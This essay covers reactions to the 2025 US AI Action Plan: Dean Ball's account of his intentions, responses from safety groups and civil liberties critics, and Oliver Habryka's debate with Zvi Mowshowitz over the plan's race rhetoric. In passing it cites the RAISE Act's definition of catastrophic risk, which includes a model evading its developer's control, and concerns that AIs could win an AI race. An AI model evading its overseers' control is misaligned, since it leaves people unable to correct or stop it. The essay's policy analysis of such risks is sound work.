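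Ball's later account is much stronger evidence. He told Cognitive Revolution that he wrote for the Washington of 2025 and for the same people a little later, when they would be 30% and then 50% more "AGI pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming. He hoped they would go back to the plan and read it differently. His example was the recommendation on priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which Mowshowitz had quoted in full. Ball said it referred obliquely to the military commandeering the country's data centers in a crisis, in language dull enough that few people noticed.

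Ball was looking back after almost a year, and people can remember their past work as more far-sighted than it was. But he expressed similar views in September 2025, soon after leaving the White House, when he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he took the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He favoured measures that would reduce catastrophic risks and also make today's products more reliable, and many of the plan's safety provisions fit that description. However, Ball can speak only for his own intentions, and the three officials who signed the introduction may have had others.

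The evidence is also weaker on loss of control than on AGI in general. Ball's example is about national power in an emergency, and the plan funds research on controlling AI but presents it as a way to make AI usable in defense. New York's legislators addressed loss of control more directly in the RAISE Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to Bot Mutiny.

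Ball gave two reasons why the plan said so little about governing advanced AI. Few people in the administration were ready to hear it, and he thought much of the work belonged to Congress, while the plan covered only executive branch action. He now thinks the plan should have been more explicit about general-purpose AI agents and about how officials could avoid panicking once AI became frightening. He said civil servants and junior appointees read the plan and are carrying it out well, but cabinet secretaries don't read every strategy document. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the secretaries in 2026, they improvised, and he thinks they began to reinvent ideas already in the plan.

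## How did people worried about AI risk respond?

Most people working on AI risk in Washington liked the plan more than they had expected, though nearly all had reservations. The harshest criticism of the review came from readers who shared Mowshowitz's worries and thought he had praised a call to race towards what they feared.

### Relief, with reservations

Almost everyone Transformer's writer spoke to in the week of the release was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan "cautiously promising." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with a lot of it. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, saw steps in the right direction but called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control and "at best a start." Bullock, whose own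 commentary listed frontier model testing first among its highlights, told the newsletter that people liked the plan because it treated safety and innovation as compatible.

Transformer called the plan "surprisingly OK" but warned that companies still had no obligation to evaluate their models, however good the science of evaluation became. It also warned that nobody knew how much money would go to interpretability and robustness research, so the plan's promise to support that work could turn out to be little more than lip service.

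Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also had a mixed response. Its press statement, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, welcomed the provisions on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and incident response, but called the targeting of state safeguards "cause for concern." Its longer analysis, *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, likened the evaluation proposals to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals. The comparison was generous, since a company can't sell a new drug without approval and the White House proposed no such condition for AI models. The analysis also warned that officials could use a vague demand for "objective" models to shut out developers they disliked.

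Anthropic published its response, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, on the day of the release. The company praised the research on interpretability and control, asked for continued investment in CAISI, and noted that many of the recommendations matched its March submission to the White House. But it also wanted developers to report publicly on their safety testing, and it opposed blocking state laws if Congress failed to act.

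Anthropic's longest objection was to selling H20 chips to China. AI models now improve partly by doing more computation while they work on a question, and the amount they can do is limited by a chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data in and out of memory. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese-made chip matched its bandwidth, and Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips. Anthropic concluded that the sales would ease a shortage that China could not fix by itself.

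Christopher Covino, a security researcher at the think tank IAPS, found it promising that the White House recognized the need for security, because a rival could steal or sabotage what America built. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI risk, listed many good things in the plan but regretted that it didn't mention AGI. Harlan Stewart, another commentator on the dangers of AI, compared the plan unfavorably with the Manhattan Project, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and Operation Warp Speed, the crash program for Covid vaccines. In those cases, governments treated the problem as urgent. Mowshowitz thought this criticism was fair and agreed that reality "does not grade on a curve", but added that people have to do what they can in the circumstances.

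### Why both camps were pleased

The plan also delighted people who think fears about AI are overblown. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic found it encouraging, while "Beff Jezos", a pseudonymous advocate of faster AI development, congratulated Dean Ball on it. He gave three reasons for this.

The first reason Mowshowitz gave was that worried readers care mostly about what the government does, while many unworried ones care about the tone, and the White House had combined responsible actions with defiant rhetoric. Another was that the worried had lowered their expectations and accepted the race for now, so both camps wanted much the same next steps, including strong export controls. He also thought people on both sides appreciated competent work.

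The explanation about tone is probably right, but it should have troubled Mowshowitz more than it did. The readers who weren't worried about AI risk included the officials who would carry out the plan. If they cared mostly about its tone, they might pursue the parts that fit that tone and neglect the rest, especially the safety provisions.

### How universal was the approval?

Mowshowitz reported Eth's remark that reactions were universally positive, and later wrote that they were "almost universally" positive. Others had the same impression. Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, described a "fairly uniform, positive assessment" on social media in the first hours, and confirmed at AI-related happy hours on Capitol Hill that the safety community was surprised. But Frazier and Transformer's writer were both sampling people who follow AI policy closely, many of whom know one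 another.

Many outside that circle opposed the plan. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collected sixteen statements, about ten of them hostile. EPIC called the plan a gift to Big Tech. Demand Progress, a campaign group, said the moratorium on state AI laws had "risen from the grave". Color of Change, a racial justice group, expected algorithms to discriminate more in housing, lending and policing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the government may choose what it buys but may not use that power to punish a developer for offering the public ideas the government dislikes.

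The ACLU argued that the president was bypassing Congress, which had just refused to override state laws. Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* called the plan a "reckless blueprint" and said it made federal funding conditional on states scrapping their consumer protections, though the plan's own wording was milder.

Some of these critics approved of parts of the plan. The Center for Democracy and Technology found it "highly unbalanced" but approved of the work on evaluations, security and open models. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, saw the plan as split between "political posturing and serious science", which is close to Mowshowitz's distinction between rhetoric and substance.

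The review also discussed a statement from Democrats in Congress, which complained that the plan had no regulatory structure and would create a "wild west" for technology companies. Mowshowitz thought their worries about bias and state laws were reasonable. He said their energy criticisms were mostly misplaced because they focused on marginal environmental harms, though they were right that the plan neglected green power. He also enjoyed seeing their statement mention AGI once, since the plan never did. Democratic opposition continued into 2026, when a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats at the House hearing on the plan again objected to overriding state laws. In support, it cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and a letter from 36 state attorneys general.

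So "almost universally positive" was a fair description of how the technology industry and most AI safety organizations reacted, but not of how civil liberties groups, consumer groups and Democrats did. Many of the critics worried about harms AI was already doing, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, and the review barely covered those. The critics agreed with Anthropic and Carson's group on state laws.

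Some people who feared AGI disapproved of the plan. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, Kelly and Martin argued that it added to the danger from AGI, and that even a modest chance of an existential threat warranted global governance of frontier research.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, made a similar but much more forceful case in a comment on the review. He called the plan "pretty terrible" and close to the worst policy work he had seen. He agreed that its drafters were competent but thought this made the plan worse, because they had applied their competence to a race that could kill everyone. He would have preferred a muddled document with fifteen priorities, which is how he remembered the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

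He compared himself to a RAND Corporation analyst who has spent a career trying to prevent nuclear war. The government announces a race for nuclear dominance and says it will triple its arsenal. The analyst's colleagues applaud because the same report also suggests spending a little more on iodine to protect people from fallout.

The analogy is only convincing to someone who thinks the buildup itself is dangerous. Warheads have few other uses, while a data center can also run a hospital's software. A reader who thinks AI will probably turn out well has no reason to accept the analogy. But Mowshowitz could not easily dismiss it, because he had written that the most likely winners of an AI race are the AIs.

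Habryka's main argument was that the plan's opening pages, which Mowshowitz had set aside, would matter much more than the recommendations Mowshowitz had graded. Because the plan isn't binding and most of its recommendations are vague, officials have to decide what they mean and which ones to pursue. Habryka expected them to take their direction from the opening pages, which describe a race for global dominance and promise a golden age to the winner. Officials could easily drop a recommendation that conflicted with that message or add something new that fitted it.

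Habryka overstated his case when he wrote that the plan did not mention catastrophic risks apart from a passage on bioweapons. The section on frontier models also covers cyberattacks and chemical and nuclear weapons. His broader complaint still holds, because these dangers all come from hostile people or governments, and he was most afraid of the AI systems themselves.

### Two readings of the same headings

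Mowshowitz answered that the substance was much better than he had expected, so Habryka rated all thirty headings in the table of contents. He called fourteen bad or worse, one of those with a question mark. He rated four of the fourteen at least "very bad": manufacturing, permits for data centers, the electrical grid, and semiconductors. He guessed that a fifteenth heading, on exporting American AI, was bad too. He leaned favorable on eight, found five wholly or mostly irrelevant, and was undecided about two.

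The two men's views on five headings show where they differed:

| Heading | Mowshowitz | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Pleasantly surprised to find it | "Kind of good"; glad of the control research, doubtful that the rest helps much |
| Evaluations | "Good stuff", though tests also help developers build stronger models | Bad as framed, because it would help developers go faster |
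| Semiconductor manufacturing | Shares the goal and wants a much bigger push | "Very very bad, basically the worst" |
| National security testing | "Excellent" | Maybe good, but could worsen an arms race |
| Biosecurity | Very helpful, not sufficient | Mostly irrelevant, could be good |

They held similar views on interpretability and national security testing. They noticed the same problem with evaluations, though Mowshowitz thought it was worth accepting. They disagreed completely about chip factories.

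Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Habryka thought this bottleneck was the best hope for a future agreement to slow AI development. If governments ever wanted to limit the training of dangerous models, they could start by controlling the supply of chips, which would be harder with more factories. Mowshowitz wanted more factories because they would strengthen America against China, and he thought the race was unavoidable for now.

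A reasonable reply to Habryka is that moving production to the United States might give the government more control over the chip supply, since American factories are subject to American law. The data centers where the chips end up could still be monitored. But this helps only if the government wants to slow down, and the plan's opening pages suggest it wants the opposite.

Counting headings can't settle the argument, because it gives a guideline on deepfakes in court the same weight as national chip policy. Habryka knew this, and said the bad items were the important ones while the good ones were "nice to haves". He was also less certain than he sounded. He thought the government's own use of AI might be the best thing in the plan, and could conceivably outweigh everything else if it led to better decisions.

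### Replies on LessWrong

Mowshowitz agreed with Habryka that the rhetoric was terrible, though he had expected worse. He denied that the plan amounted to the "full economic mobilization" Habryka saw in it, or that it had damaged the prospects for a treaty. He told Habryka that, given what the administration had already said and done, "you shouldn't be crying about that more than you were last ..." He repeated that he could hardly imagine a better plan from the people who had to approve this one.

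Habryka said he could imagine this administration making the prevention of an AI race its diplomatic priority, since it had published many reports with unpredictable positions and liked to advertise its peace negotiations. He would even have settled for a plan that mostly ignored the subject. This seems too hopeful, because the January order that commissioned the plan had already made "global AI dominance" the goal, and a drafter who proposed de-escalation would have been defying the assignment. His complaint about the review's wording was more convincing. He would have accepted a verdict that the plan was awful but better than expected, but Mowshowitz had called it good.

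Other readers were divided. One doubted that the plan was even competent, because the administration's policies on energy, chips, science, skilled workers and allies contradicted the plan's main recommendations. Another argued that safety advocates had almost no political capital with this White House and should be amazed to have won any concessions. A third had deferred to Mowshowitz's view and then to Habryka's, decided that the two cancelled out, and went back to thinking the plan was bad.

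After talking with Habryka, Mowshowitz conceded that he should have put more emphasis on how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall course. He saw little point in editing the post because most of its readers had already finished it, but he promised to return to the subject in a later one.

One commenter urged Mowshowitz to avoid partisan remarks, arguing that many people already had opinions about Trump, while very few could explain what a policy told agencies to do and how they might do it well. The commenter thought such remarks would only put off the officials who might learn from him. This is sensible advice about influence, but it doesn't answer Habryka, who objected to the AI race whichever party ran it. If the plan's opening pages steer the agencies, a careful account of what the agencies will do has to cover those pages.

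### The follow-up

Mowshowitz kept his promise soon afterwards in *The Week in AI Governance*, in a section headed "The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric". He accepted much of Habryka's argument about how the plan would work, writing that such a document, even without legal force, "might have a lot of its impact due to the rhetoric instead".

He also changed his mind about the plan's effect on treaties. Under the review he had said that nothing in the plan, including its rhetoric, made international cooperation less likely. Now he wrote that the proposals did no harm to future cooperation but the rhetoric was "a completely different story", because talk of a race pushes China to race harder. In the same post he discussed a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker's team on how America and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The team thought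 strong verification was possible, partly because frontier models need thousands of specialized chips and inspectors could ignore ordinary computers. But Baker expected only a few speculative methods to exist in three years at the current pace of research. Mowshowitz wanted governments to prepare for such a deal whether or not they ever made one.

He would still be "actively happy" to see most of the proposals carried out, and he thought the drafters had done as well as they could when people like David Sacks could veto their work. He still didn't mind officials being too optimistic if they took the necessary precautions, but he now put more weight on that condition. He warned that the chances of survival get much worse if officials dismiss the main dangers altogether.

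He was newly worried that officials might misread praise for the plan, including his own. They might take approval of the proposals as approval of the race, or as agreement that the plan was sufficient and its omissions didn't need discussing. He had just read a *Wall Street Journal* editorial that praised the plan for helping to beat China and dismissed the idea of cooperation.

Mowshowitz also looked in a summary of Michael Kratsios's remarks for early signs of which part of the plan would guide policy. Kratsios had called the previous administration's approach "fear-driven". Mowshowitz thought an official could say that and still act sensibly, as the plan's drafters had, but only with deliberate effort, because officials would naturally drift towards treating every precaution as fear. Kratsios's wish for CAISI to concentrate on technical measurement standards instead of "vague notions"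 of safety suggested that this drift had begun. Mowshowitz feared that this focus would rule out work on the most important problems, because nobody could yet measure them.

Some evidence already supported his worry about praise. On 24 July, the day after the plan's release, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) gathered about fifty endorsements, from Meta and Palantir to trade groups for soft drinks and real estate. The White House included Anthropic's endorsement and kept its closing mention of catastrophic risks and strong export controls, but cut the company's objections to the H20 sales and to blocking state laws, as well as its request for public reporting on safety tests.

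Four days later, Frazier took the warm reception as a sign of a new consensus that halting AI development was "definitively off the table". Many of the people whose approval he described would not have agreed.

Anthropic later made use of its praise for the plan too. In October 2025, after criticism from Sacks raised doubts about the company's relations with the White House, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on how much the two agreed. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) listed among his points the company's public support for the plan, its federal contracts and its hiring of former Trump officials.
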